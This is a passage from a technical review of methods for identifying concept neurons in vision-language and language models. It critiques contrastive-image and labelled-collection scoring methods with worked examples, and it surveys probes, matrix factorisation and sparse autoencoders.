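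The second test is better because it uses activations on real photographs. The researchers took 20 COCO images for each of eight categories, from "bench" to "person". They averaged the neurons' activations at every patch, weighted by membership, and kept the top 5% of the map. This region overlapped the object's outline more than the regions found using the same number of neurons chosen by either older score. For a chair in one photograph, the overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), was 0.52, against 0.31 for the contribution score and 0.34 for the gradient score. The IoU was 0.47 for a fire hydrant in another photograph and 0.64 for a pizza.

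The method selected these neurons from their activity on caption tokens in generated images, but they also pick out the object among the visual tokens of real photographs. This is the paper's best evidence that they respond to what the picture shows. The test used a plain average for the older methods and a weighted average for the new one, so part of the gain may come from the weights. The test also kept a fixed 5% of the map, which limits the score for large objects. For example, a couch that fills a fifth of the photograph can't score above 0.25, however accurately the neurons locate it.

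### Why so many of the neurons sit in late layers

In both models, the sets contain few neurons from early layers, and the number peaks in higher layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, it rises again in the last layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that concept neurons in the last layer can act directly on the output in a model built only for understanding, while Janus-Pro also needs that layer to generate images.

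Much of the pattern may simply be because the method ranks raw differences and activations tend to be larger in later layers. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) reports that the average size of a feed-forward neuron's activation is low in shallow layers and grows with depth. A late neuron can therefore outrank an early one that responds far more distinctively.

Dividing each difference by the usual spread of that neuron's activations, as in the calibrated concept profiles, would correct for this. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly rescales each neuron's average activation against its own values over all samples. Without such a correction, the layer distribution is weak evidence of where a model handles concepts.

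### Question words, amplification and suppression

To show a practical use, Wang and colleagues tried to improve the models' answers to questions about images by strengthening the relevant neurons. They also extended the search to neurons for seven question words: "what", "why", "who", "which", "where", "how" and "how many".

For these, the image stays the same and the text changes. One input is a question, and the other is a statement that replaces the question word with the answer. For example, "what is on the grass" might become "a dog is on the grass". The researchers use 500 such pairs for each word, subtract the average activations over the text tokens, and continue as before. The sets contain an average of 1,022 neurons in LLaVA-NeXT and 1,588 in Janus-Pro. These neurons begin to appear in large numbers in the middle layers, and their number increases sharply in the last layers.

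The two texts in a pair like this differ in more than the question word. One asks for something and the other contains the answer, so the selected neurons may respond to questions in general or to the missing answer. Comparing "who" questions with "where" questions would help distinguish these possibilities.

During question answering, the researchers multiply each neuron's activation by

$$1 + \lambda_x\,\mu_x + \lambda_q\,\mu_q$$

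where $\mu_x$ is its membership in the set for an object in the image, $\mu_q$ its membership in the set for the question word, and the two $\lambda$ values set the overall strength. In LLaVA-NeXT, $\lambda_x$ is 0.5, so a neuron with a membership of 0.8 for "dog" gets 1.4 times its normal activation. In Janus-Pro, both values are only 0.02. This table shows the accuracy in percent with both kinds of neuron amplified, compared with no change and with a membership fixed at 0.5 for every neuron in the sets:

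| Model and test | No change | Fixed at 0.5 | By membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, COCO-QA | 64.51 | 62.11 | 64.74 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, VQA v2 | 58.85 | 58.66 | 59.06 |
| Janus-Pro, COCO-QA | 55.01 | 54.96 | 55.12 |
| Janus-Pro, VQA v2 | 51.80 | 51.83 | 51.98 |

The gains over the unchanged model are between 0.11 and 0.23 percentage points. Scores fell on some question types, such as "how many" questions for LLaVA-NeXT on COCO-QA, where the score went from 72.81% to 72.28%. The researchers don't report how they chose the $\lambda$ values, and with effects this small, choosing them on the test questions could account for the whole gain.

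The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers determined which objects an image contains. For a question about which fruit is on top, they amplified the neurons for "apple", "banana" and "bowl", and the model's answer changed from "apple" to the correct "banana". If the list of objects comes from COCO's human labels, the amplification gives the model information that it would otherwise have to infer from the image.

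The comparison with fixed memberships is meant to show that the degrees of membership matter. But if most neurons in a set have a membership well below 0.5, the fixed version amplifies them much more in total and may do harm for that reason alone. Shuffling the real degrees among the neurons would keep the total the same and test whether it matters which neuron has which degree.

The opposite experiment had a larger effect. On COCO-QA, setting the selected neurons in LLaVA-NeXT to zero lowered performance by around 10%, although they make up less than 1% of the total. Zeroing the same number of random neurons changed almost nothing. The selected neurons clearly contribute to question answering. However, the researchers didn't test whether zeroing the "pizza" neurons hurts questions about dogs as much as zeroing the "dog" neurons does, so it is unclear whether the "dog" neurons matter for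 dogs in particular.

### Seeing a dog and writing "dog"

The most serious problem is that the subtraction compares captions with different words. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 at the word "dog" in any text and 0 everywhere else. Counting each word as one token, its average is 4/6, or 0.67, in the caption "a dog swimming in the water" and 0 in "water with ripples". Its contrast is therefore 0.67, although it responds only to the word the model has just written. A neuron that responds to the word "a" in the same way gets the same contrast. Checking that the contrast is stable across images rules out some of these neurons, but not those that respond to something that accompanies nearly every dog, such as the word "dog".

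The contrast also depends on the caption's length. If the model had described the swimming dog in twelve words instead of six, the word neuron's contrast would have been half as large.

In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied 150 concepts in Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 62 layers. For each concept, they derived one direction in the residual stream from a picture and another from a text prompt naming the concept. The picture direction was closest to the same concept's text direction in only 4% of cases at layer 13, but in 67% at layer 53. Adding the text direction to the visual tokens never produced a report of seeing the concept, at any layer or strength tested. Adding the picture direction did so in up to 62% of trials. These results concern whole residual streams and a different model, but they suggest that a search that mixes pictures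 and text prompts will group together neurons with different functions.

Scoring both images on one fixed caption would separate them. This is a proposal; Wang and colleagues didn't do it. Instead of letting the model write, the researcher supplies the caption as text and records the activations at the same tokens for both images. Running two captions on both images gives four combinations. One caption names the dog, and the other is neutral and true of both versions, such as "water with ripples". Four invented neurons show what the combinations can tell apart:

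| Neuron responds to | Dog image, dog caption | Dog image, neutral caption | Noised image, dog caption | Noised image, neutral caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs in the image | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The word "dog" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| The word "dog" without a dog | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The published method subtracts the last column from the first, so the first two neurons both get a contrast of 2. With the neutral caption on both images, the first neuron still gets 2 and the second gets 0. The two columns for the noised image measure the response to the word, and only the third neuron responds to both the image and the word. The table includes the fourth neuron because Kim and colleagues found neurons like it in LLaVA 1.5. With only the dog caption, this neuron would get a contrast of −2 and could be mistaken for one that the sight of a dog suppresses.

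Other studies have changed the image while keeping the text fixed, but they measured a model's predictions rather than its neurons. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) keeps the dialogue the same while an image generator redraws the region that shows the object. Small transformers trained for the study predicted the object's name better with the matching picture. Wang and colleagues' method could also redraw the region instead of adding noise, which would avoid leaving a dog-shaped patch of static.

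Even with a fixed caption, some late neurons will be active because the model is predicting the next word. After the opening "a", a model that sees the dog predicts "dog", whatever the supplied caption says next. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to find the positions where the image affects these predictions. At each token of a fixed response, they measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change when they replace the image with a damaged version. In the answers they studied, only a small fraction of tokens depended strongly on the image. *Are We Rewarding the Wrong Module?* (2026) reports that 3.2% of the reasoning tokens accounted for 74.1% of the total dependence. Those were long chains of reasoning, and a short caption probably depends on the image for a larger share of its words.

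The same measurement can sort the tokens of the fixed caption by how much the next-word probabilities change. If a neuron's contrast appears only at tokens where they change a lot, the neuron is probably helping to choose a word. If the contrast also appears where the probabilities are nearly identical, the neuron more likely reflects what is in the picture. Recording at the visual tokens would avoid the problem, but it would miss neurons that become active only when the model describes the picture.

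## Scoring neurons over large labelled collections

Matched pairs take work to make, and many concepts have none. Labelled collections are easier to find, and COCO has object labels for more than 100,000 photographs. A researcher can run such a collection through the model, score every neuron by how closely its activation follows a label, and study the neurons with the highest scores. Without matched pairs, a neuron that scores high for "fire hydrant" may be responding to the street around the hydrant, so the score is more reliable when many of the photographs without hydrants also show streets.

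### One number per input

For each image, a neuron in LLaVA 1.5 produces 576 activations from the image tokens alone, but a label such as "fire hydrant" applies to the whole image. The researcher therefore has to decide which activations to use and how to combine them before computing a score.

Activations at the visual tokens mostly reflect the image. At text tokens after the image, they reflect both the image and the words, and at the last token they also reflect what the model is about to write. A neuron selected at the last token may therefore respond to the upcoming answer "hydrant" rather than to a hydrant in the image.

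Small objects make it hard to choose between the mean and the maximum activation as a neuron's score. Suppose a hydrant covers 6 of an image's 576 patches, and a neuron has an activation of 5 on those patches and 0 elsewhere. Its mean is only about 0.05, lower than that of a neuron with an activation of 0.1 on every patch of tarmac and sky. Its maximum is 5, but a neuron whose activations are pure noise with a spread of 1 will usually have a maximum of about 3, whatever the image shows. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of tokens, so longer sentences and larger images tend to get higher scores.

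Averaging the highest 1% of patches, about six here, is a reasonable compromise because it reduces the effect of any one odd patch. If the collection includes outlines or boxes around the hydrants, the researcher can average over the patches inside them. The photographs without hydrants then need regions of similar size, such as boxes around other objects. Using the maximum for one group and the mean for the other would inflate every neuron's score.

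The ranking of inputs also depends on whether the researcher records the value before or after the nonlinearity. In a plain ReLU neuron, both values rank inputs in the same order, except that all negative values become ties at zero after the ReLU. In a gated neuron, the order can reverse. If one photograph gives a gate value of 3 and an input term of 1, and another gives a gate value of 1 and an input term of 5, the first ranks higher by gate value. With a SiLU nonlinearity, their activations are about 2.9 and 3.7, so the second ranks higher by what the neuron contributes.

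### Three scores on ten photographs

Suppose a collection has two photographs of hydrants, four of cars and four of dogs. After pooling, three invented neurons have these activations:

| Photographs | Neuron G | Neuron H | Neuron J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hydrants | 5, 5 | 9, 1 | 1, −3 |
| 4 cars | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −2, −2 |
| 4 dogs | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −2, −2 |

The standardised mean difference divides the activation contrast by the usual spread within the two groups:

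$$d = \frac{\bar a_{+}-\bar a_{-}}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{+}(a-\bar a_{+})^2+\sum_{-}(a-\bar a_{-})^2}{n-2}}$$

The plus sign marks inputs with the concept, the minus sign marks inputs without it, and $n$ is the total number of inputs. G averages 5 on hydrants and 2 on the other inputs, with a spread of 2, so $d$ is 1.5.

Average precision (AP) uses only the order of the inputs. The researcher sorts the photographs from highest to lowest activation, notes what share of the photographs down to each hydrant are hydrants, and averages those shares. With $m$ hydrants, of which the $k$-th appears at rank $r_k$,

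$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

H places its hydrants first and sixth, which gives (1/1 + 2/6) / 2, or 0.67.

The entropy score ignores how strong an activation is. For each category $c$, it takes the share $p_c$ of inputs with an activation above zero. It then rescales these shares to sum to 1 and measures how evenly they are spread:

$$q_c = \frac{p_c}{\sum_{c'}p_{c'}}, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_c q_c\log_2 q_c$$

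Low entropy means that the neuron fires mostly in a few categories. Neuron J fires for half of the hydrants and nothing else, so its entropy is 0. Neuron G fires for every hydrant and every car, so its entropy is 1 bit. Published studies usually count tokens instead of whole inputs.

| Score | G | H | J | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference | 1.50 | 1.79 | 0 | H |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | G |
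| Entropy in bits (lower is more selective) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0 | J |

Each score picks a different neuron. H has the largest mean difference because one hydrant activates it very strongly, although it barely responds to the other. G's activations rank both hydrants first, but it responds almost as strongly to cars. J has the lowest entropy even though its average activation is the same with and without a hydrant.

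Selectivity measures also disagree on real networks. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared several measures on units of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Precision and a measure based on mean activity made units look more selective than they were. The most selective units missed many images of their object, fired for many other images, or both. Reporting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate makes these errors visible. With a threshold of 3, G detects both hydrants but also fires for half of the other photographs, while H detects one hydrant and has no false alarms.

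*Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) introduced the entropy score to find neurons for particular languages. It keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and excludes those that rarely fire. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this exclusion is necessary because neurons that are inactive everywhere can trivially have low entropy. That paper requires a neuron's highest firing frequency to reach the 95th percentile of all firing frequencies. A neuron that passes can still respond to several categories, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method counts such a neuron as specific to each of them.

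For small objects, this floor can remove the neurons a study is meant to find. In the example above, a neuron that fires on every hydrant patch and nowhere else is active on only about 1% of the visual tokens. Many less selective neurons fire far more often, so the hydrant neuron would probably fall below the 95th percentile. Counting only the patches inside the object's outline avoids this problem.

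### When the concept is rare

The scores also react differently to how common the concept is. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 2 on 90% of hydrant photographs and on 1% of other photographs, and about 0 on the rest. Its behaviour is the same in both columns below, and only the collection changes:

| Score | Half the photographs show hydrants | 1 in 1,000 does |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised mean difference | 4.0 | 8.9 |
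| Average precision | 0.96 | 0.07 |
| Entropy, hydrants against the rest | 0.09 bits | 0.09 bits |

In a collection of 100,000 photographs, 100 of which show hydrants, the neuron fires on 90 of the hydrant photographs and 999 of the others. Only 8% of its strong activations are therefore on hydrants, so average precision falls. The mean difference improves because photographs without hydrants now largely determine the spread, and the neuron's activation varies less on them than on hydrant photographs. Entropy stays the same because it compares how often the neuron fires within each category.

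A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the share of inputs that contain the concept. *ExpertLens* (2025), which looks for neurons that distinguish everyday concepts such as "dog", uses average precision thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance if half of the inputs contain the concept, but very good if one in 1,000 does. Scores can be compared across concepts only if each concept appears in the same share of inputs.

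### Average precision on sentences and personality items

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, ranked units in text models by their average precision on each of 1,641 concepts. Each concept had 100 to 1,000 positive sentences, which contained it, and up to 1,000 negative sentences, which did not. A unit's response to a sentence was its maximum activation over that sentence. For 1,344 concepts, the negative sentences did not contain the keyword. For the other 297, they contained the keyword in a different sense, as with "note" meaning a reminder and "note" in music.

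In RoBERTa-Large, the best unit scored above 0.90 for almost every concept whose negative sentences lacked the concept's word. For concepts whose negatives contained the same word, the best scores varied widely and many concepts had no good detector. A unit that only recognises the word "note" can score well against sentences without it, so a high score on the easier comparison is weak evidence that a unit detects meaning.

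Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, applied the same score to personality. They used a standard questionnaire whose 60 statements are divided among five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. For each trait, its 12 statements were the positives and the other 48 were the negatives, so a random ranking would score about 0.2. The study covers only text. In its main model, Llama-3-8B, the 1,000 best units for each trait were most common in layers 6 to 11 and 16 to 19.

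The researchers recorded each unit's value before the nonlinearity, at the last token of the prompt. The prompt listed the five traits and asked the model to name the right one. This was just before the answer, so the selected units may represent the trait in the statement, the name the model was about to write, or both.

The top 10% of units for different traits overlapped less than random sets would. The scoring partly explains this. Every statement about extraversion is a negative example for agreeableness, so a unit that responds to both traits scores worse on each. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that their method doesn't search for shared units.

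They also set selected units to very high or very low values. For some traits, changing the top 30% of units in layer 16 made a linear classifier applied to that layer predict the intended trait in more than 80% of cases. The model's own answers were harder to change. Altering 30% of the units across the whole model produced the intended answer at most about half the time, and altering layer 16 alone almost never did.

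### Visual domains and cultures

Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, extended the entropy score to multimodal models. They compared five sets of images paired with questions, covering everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving and aerial photographs. They ran about 20 million tokens from each set through LLaVA-NeXT. They counted how often each neuron's value after the activation function was above zero, pooling image and text tokens, and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

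In LLaVA-NeXT's language model, the researchers assigned 2,120 neurons to aerial images, 1,536 to driving, 915 to medicine, 683 to everyday scenes and 423 to documents. Deactivating these neurons had little effect. Accuracy fell from 42.5% to 41.0% on aerial images and rose from 34.4% to 34.5% on medical images, while the driving score rose from 20.6 to 24.2. When they also deactivated the selected neurons in the vision encoder and the connector, accuracy on aerial images fell to 38.5%.

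Deactivating the chosen language-model neurons changed the model's final hidden states by at most 0.1%. Huo and colleagues conclude that the model makes poor use of domain-specific information, but a simpler explanation is that the score selected neurons that do very little. Entropy depends on how often a neuron fires, not how strongly, so a neuron with tiny activations can rank first.

A later comparison tested several scores on the same data. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, looked for neurons associated with 25 cultures, using English questions about images from different countries. They recorded how often the gate was positive, on questions the model answered correctly, and deactivated 1% of the neurons for each culture. The table gives the change in accuracy for the neurons' own culture minus the average change for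 other cultures, in percentage points. More negative numbers mean a more specific effect:

| Score | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pangea-7B | LLaVA 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency alone | −0.08 | +0.11 | +0.24 |
| Entropy | −0.05 | −0.38 | +0.01 |
| Difference from the mean frequency | −3.33 | −2.86 | −0.93 |
| Margin over the second-highest culture | −4.88 | −3.61 | −0.76 |

The margin score assigns each neuron to the culture for which it fires most often and subtracts its frequency for the runner-up. It did best in two models, and the simple difference did best in the third. In LLaVA, accuracy fell by 4.4 points without the neurons chosen by entropy, but it fell just as much for other cultures. This is probably partly because the researchers selected the low-entropy neurons that fired most often for each culture, which allowed the same neuron to be chosen for many cultures.

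### Why a "medical image" neuron is not a "tumour" neuron

A score can only reflect the distinctions in the labels. *MMNeuron* compares medical images with streets, documents and aerial views, so it could select a neuron that responds to grey images on a black background, to anatomical words in the questions, or to anything else that sets the medical dataset apart, even if the neuron doesn't detect tumours.

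Relabelling the same collection doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 images are medical, and 50 of those show a tumour. A neuron activates at 1 on every medical image and at 0 on everything else. With "tumour" as the label, its average precision is about 0.5, ten times the chance level of 0.05, and its standardised mean difference is 4.3. Among the medical images alone, its average precision is still about 0.5, but that is now the chance level, and its mean difference is zero.

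A search for tumour neurons therefore needs tumour-free scans of the same organs, from the same kinds of scanner, as negatives. Even then, a neuron can score well by responding to arrows or labels, because published scans often mark the tumour. Similarly, a search for fire hydrant neurons should compare hydrants with other objects on the pavement and leave images of beaches and kitchens out of the main score.

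### Two-stage filtering

When a collection marks where each object is, researchers can combine labels with edited images. In *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering*, Sato and Takagi (2025) used COCO's bounding boxes to remove objects from photographs and fill the gaps. They used three photographs of each of 30 kinds of object, such as fire hydrants. They studied MiniGPT-4, which passes 64 visual tokens to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

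In the first stage, the researchers subtract each neuron's activations on the edited image from those on the original, one visual token at a time. A neuron passes if the difference exceeds a threshold at any token. This suits small objects, but noise at any one of the 64 tokens can also make a neuron pass. They set the thresholds by hand, with values between 0.8 and 2.5 in the examples they list.

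The second stage computes a gradient score for the object's token in the caption, much as Schwettmann and colleagues did, and drops neurons that score below a second threshold. This stage therefore uses the vocabulary to select neurons, and the researchers use it again when they describe the selected neurons by vocabulary projection. Among the neurons for "pizza", one promotes "bread" and "Baker", while another promotes fragments such as "dorf" and "tring".

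To test the neurons, Sato and Takagi added strong noise to their activations at the visual tokens. They measured how often the object disappeared from the caption and how often other objects stayed in the captions of other images:

| Selection method | Target disappears | Other objects stay |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Contribution score | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Two-stage filtering | 0.77 | 0.70 |

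Two-stage filtering removed the target about as often as the gradient score did and caused much less damage elsewhere, which is encouraging. The comparison with the contribution score is unfair because Pan and colleagues designed that score for the last token, but the researchers averaged it over the visual tokens. The averaged score selected mostly neurons in the final layer, where noise at a visual token can't affect the caption because no attention block follows.

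### Requiring a response in both modalities

To find neurons that respond to hydrants in both images and text, a researcher can score each neuron separately on photographs and on sentences, and then keep the lower of the two scores. The average can hide a missing response. For example:

| Neuron | Image score | Text score | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
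| L | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.45 | 1.4 |

The average ranks K first, although K hardly responds to text. Brain-imaging researchers use the same principle to find effects that hold in several datasets. *Image-Based Meta- and Mega-Analysis (IBMMA)* describes taking the minimum as strict and averaging as lenient, since averaging can accept an effect that isn't significant in every dataset. *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging* calls the corresponding significance test an intersection–union test, which accepts the joint claim only if the largest p-value is significant.

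A neuron's image and text scores have to be on the same scale. Raw activation differences aren't comparable if the neuron varies more on text than on images. Standardised differences and ranks work better, as do average precisions computed with the same share of positives in both modalities. For neurons that respond with negative activations, the researcher should flip the sign in both modalities, so that a positive response to photographs and a negative one to sentences don't count as agreement.

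Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, use ranks to compare sounds with written descriptions. They average the full gated activation over the audio tokens of a sound such as a dog barking, and separately over the tokens of sentences such as "This is the sound of a dog." For each modality, they subtract the average for the other labels and list the highest-scoring neurons. They keep only neurons on both lists, which is equivalent to setting a cutoff on each neuron's worse rank.

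For animal sounds in Qwen2.5-Omni, each list had 200 neurons. The audio and text lists for the same animal had an average IoU of 0.245, compared with 0.0002 for random lists. But lists for different animals still reached 0.093. Much of the overlap is not specific to the animal, so mismatched labels are a better comparison than random neurons.

The written descriptions contained the label itself, so the researchers also replaced words such as "angry" with synonyms such as "furious". In Qwen2.5-Omni, the neuron sets found with synonyms overlapped with the original sets at an IoU of about 0.52, compared with 0.04–0.05 for different emotions. This suggests that many of the neurons respond to more than one word.

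Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, compare how three models perceive emotion in speech and in faces. For each of five emotions, they took 100 voice recordings and 100 photographs of faces that the model had recognised correctly. They scored each neuron separately on speech and faces, by how much more often its gate was positive for its top emotion than for the second, and kept the top 0.5%. The speech and face sets overlapped only slightly, but generally more for the same emotion than for different ones.

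The researchers then deactivated each set and tested it on both tasks. This table shows the accuracy in percent on the emotion that the neurons were selected for, with the model's overall accuracy for comparison:

| Model | Test | No change | Face neurons off | Speech neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | Faces | 60.5 | 34.7 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Speech | 35.9 | 27.3 | 20.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Faces | 64.0 | 53.7 | 58.7 |
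| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Speech | 27.5 | 23.3 | 22.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Faces | 48.6 | 38.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Speech | 36.9 | 29.6 | 25.2 |

Deactivating neurons selected on one kind of input also affected accuracy on the other, but in every test, the neurons selected on that test's own kind of input had the larger effect. Deactivating random sets changed accuracy by about one point at most. Because the researchers deactivated whole sets, the results don't show whether the few neurons in both selected sets caused the effect on the other kind of input.

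Both tasks also asked the model to choose an emotion from a list, so some of the shared neurons may help with that choice rather than with recognising anger. The speech sets for MiniCPM-o are especially uncertain because its accuracy on speech was 27.5%, and guessing among five options would give 20%. If the model guessed whenever it didn't recognise the emotion, about two thirds of the correct answers the researchers used to select neurons were lucky guesses.

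## When a concept is spread over many neurons

A search that scores neurons one at a time can find no good hydrant neuron even in a model that captions every hydrant correctly. The concept may be spread over several neurons that each respond only weakly or only to some hydrants. The neurons that respond to hydrants may also be polysemantic, responding to other concepts too, so that none of them looks selective. In both cases, the researcher has to look at combinations of neurons.

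### Two neurons, three concepts

Suppose neurons P and Q have these activations at the patches that show an object:

| Object | P | Q | P + Q | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrant | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Post box | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bollard | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

P has the same activation for hydrants and post boxes, and Q has the same activation for hydrants and bollards. If the three objects are equally common, P has an activation contrast of 1 for both hydrants and post boxes. But the two neurons together separate all three objects, because P + Q is above 3 only for hydrants, P − Q is above 1 only for post boxes, and P − Q is below −1 only for bollards.

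Adding the neurons' maxima can go wrong when objects appear together. If a photograph shows a post box and a bollard, each neuron reaches a maximum of 2, and the sum is 4, the value for a hydrant. Adding the activations at each patch before taking the maximum over the image gives the correct 2.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, describe a possible real case in Gemma 3 4B, using only text. When the model translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also fires for "transparent", another for colour words in general, and the third for similar-sounding tokens such as "ted". They also trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates a feed-forward block using only a few active features at a time. One of its features fired only on "red" in the contexts they examined. That feature's output direction had a cosine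 similarity of 0.78 with a weighted sum of those three neurons and a fourth, compared with 0.58 for the closest single neuron. They call this evidence weak, and it comes from one prompt.

### Groups, directions and features

Researchers describe shared concepts in several ways, which need different data and support different claims:

| Unit | What it needs | What it can show | What remains open |
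|---|---|---|---|
| Group of neurons | A score for each neuron and a cut-off | These parts of the model jointly affect an output | What each neuron contributes |
| Direction from a probe | Examples labelled for the concept | A weighted sum of activations separates the labels | Whether the model uses that sum |
| Direction from matrix factorisation | Many vectors and a chosen number of directions | Some patterns recur across the vectors | Whether a pattern matches one concept |
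| Sparse autoencoder feature | A large collection of vectors and a second network | A sparse pattern helps to rebuild the vectors | Whether the model has a matching part |

Wang and colleagues' fuzzy sets are groups of neurons, but each neuron had to score well on its own. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested groups by their joint effect in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "the parents". They ranked neurons by a gradient-based estimate of each neuron's effect on the scores of the two verb forms. When they kept about 200 neurons and fixed all others at their average activations, the model preferred the correct verb almost as strongly as before.

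The number of neurons in a group depended on where the measurement was made. Groups chosen by activation were about 100 times smaller than groups chosen from the values in the block's output, where the output weights have already mixed the neurons' activations together. Earlier comparisons between neurons and autoencoders often used those output values, which made neurons look worse than they are.

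In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that a small group of neurons can have a recognisable role, but the 23 neurons are less than a tenth of those the method found.

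A probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. P + Q with a threshold of 3 is a simple example. A probe's weights can be misleading because it may use neurons that don't respond to the concept. Suppose neuron R responds to hydrants and to bright images, while neuron S responds only to bright images. R − S isolates the hydrant, so a probe may give S a large negative weight. The difference-in-means direction is the average activation vector for images with the concept minus the average for images without it, so each entry is one neuron's activation contrast. It avoids giving S a large weight if the two sets of images are matched for brightness.

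A probe can also be accurate without identifying what a neuron mainly responds to. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, and the neurons chosen for them reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.988. But in ordinary web text, the chosen neuron's strongest activation almost never fell on the phrase. With transcoder features, the strongest activation fell on the phrase for 75.6% of phrases. A study of "fire hydrant" should therefore check a neuron's strongest activations on unrelated text as well as its score on labelled sentences.

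### Finding several directions behind one word

Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, brought matrix factorisation, an approach already familiar from image classifiers, to models that write captions. For the word "dog", they collected about 3,700 images that produced the word in a caption. They saved the residual stream in layer 31 of 32 at the position where the model was about to write "dog". These vectors form the columns of a matrix $Z$, which the method approximates as a product:

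$$\min_{U,V}\ \lVert Z-UV\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert V\rVert_1, \qquad V\ge 0$$

The 20 columns of $U$ are directions, and $V$ holds the amount of each direction in each image. The amounts can't be negative, and the second term pushes most of them towards zero. In a captioning model built on the language model OPT-6.7B, the directions for "dog" included ones for hot dogs, black dogs, puppies, and dogs with cats. The method also worked on LLaVA 1.5.

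The method uses the vocabulary twice, though not in the factorisation itself. The token "dog" determines which vectors go into the matrix, and the researchers then name each direction by vocabulary projection, keeping only the readable English words among the top 15 tokens. For a name such as "traffic light", the method takes the vector at the last token, but the words describing each direction are still single tokens.

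In early layers, these words matched the images no better than random words did, and the match improved from around layers 20 to 25. Parekh and colleagues take this as the point where multimodal structure begins to appear. But vocabulary projections often fail in early layers, so the directions there may have been meaningful even though the projected words didn't match the images.

A direction can be polysemantic too. The researchers labelled 160 test images by hand and, for each direction, checked the images on which its activation exceeded half its maximum. For the "hot dog" direction, all of these images showed hot dogs, and for "black dog", 93.3% showed black dogs. For "bulldog", only 50% showed bulldogs, partly because that direction also responded to toy dogs.

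### Sparse autoencoders on the vision encoder

A sparse autoencoder learns one large dictionary instead of a separate factorisation for each word. In its basic form, it turns a vector $x$ into feature activations $f$ and then rebuilds the vector:

$$f=\text{ReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}=fW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training brings $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most features at zero. For P and Q, the autoencoder could learn the features ReLU(P + Q − 3), ReLU(P − Q − 1) and ReLU(Q − P − 1). Each feature is 1 for one of the three objects and 0 for the other two, and the decoder can turn the hydrant feature back into the activations (2, 2).

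Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained such networks on CLIP and three other vision encoders. To measure how focused a feature is, they introduced a monosemanticity score:

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

Here $\tilde a_n$ is the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$, measured by a separate image model. Suppose two hydrant photographs have a similarity of 0.9, and a beach photograph has a similarity of 0.1 to each. A feature with activations of 1, 1 and 0 on these images scores 0.9. If its activation on the beach photograph rises to 0.5, the score falls to 0.5.

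In a user study, 71 people on Mechanical Turk compared 1,000 pairs of image sets. Each set held the 16 images that most activated one unit. Three people judged each pair, choosing the set whose images were more similar to each other and focused on the same thing. The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6%, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

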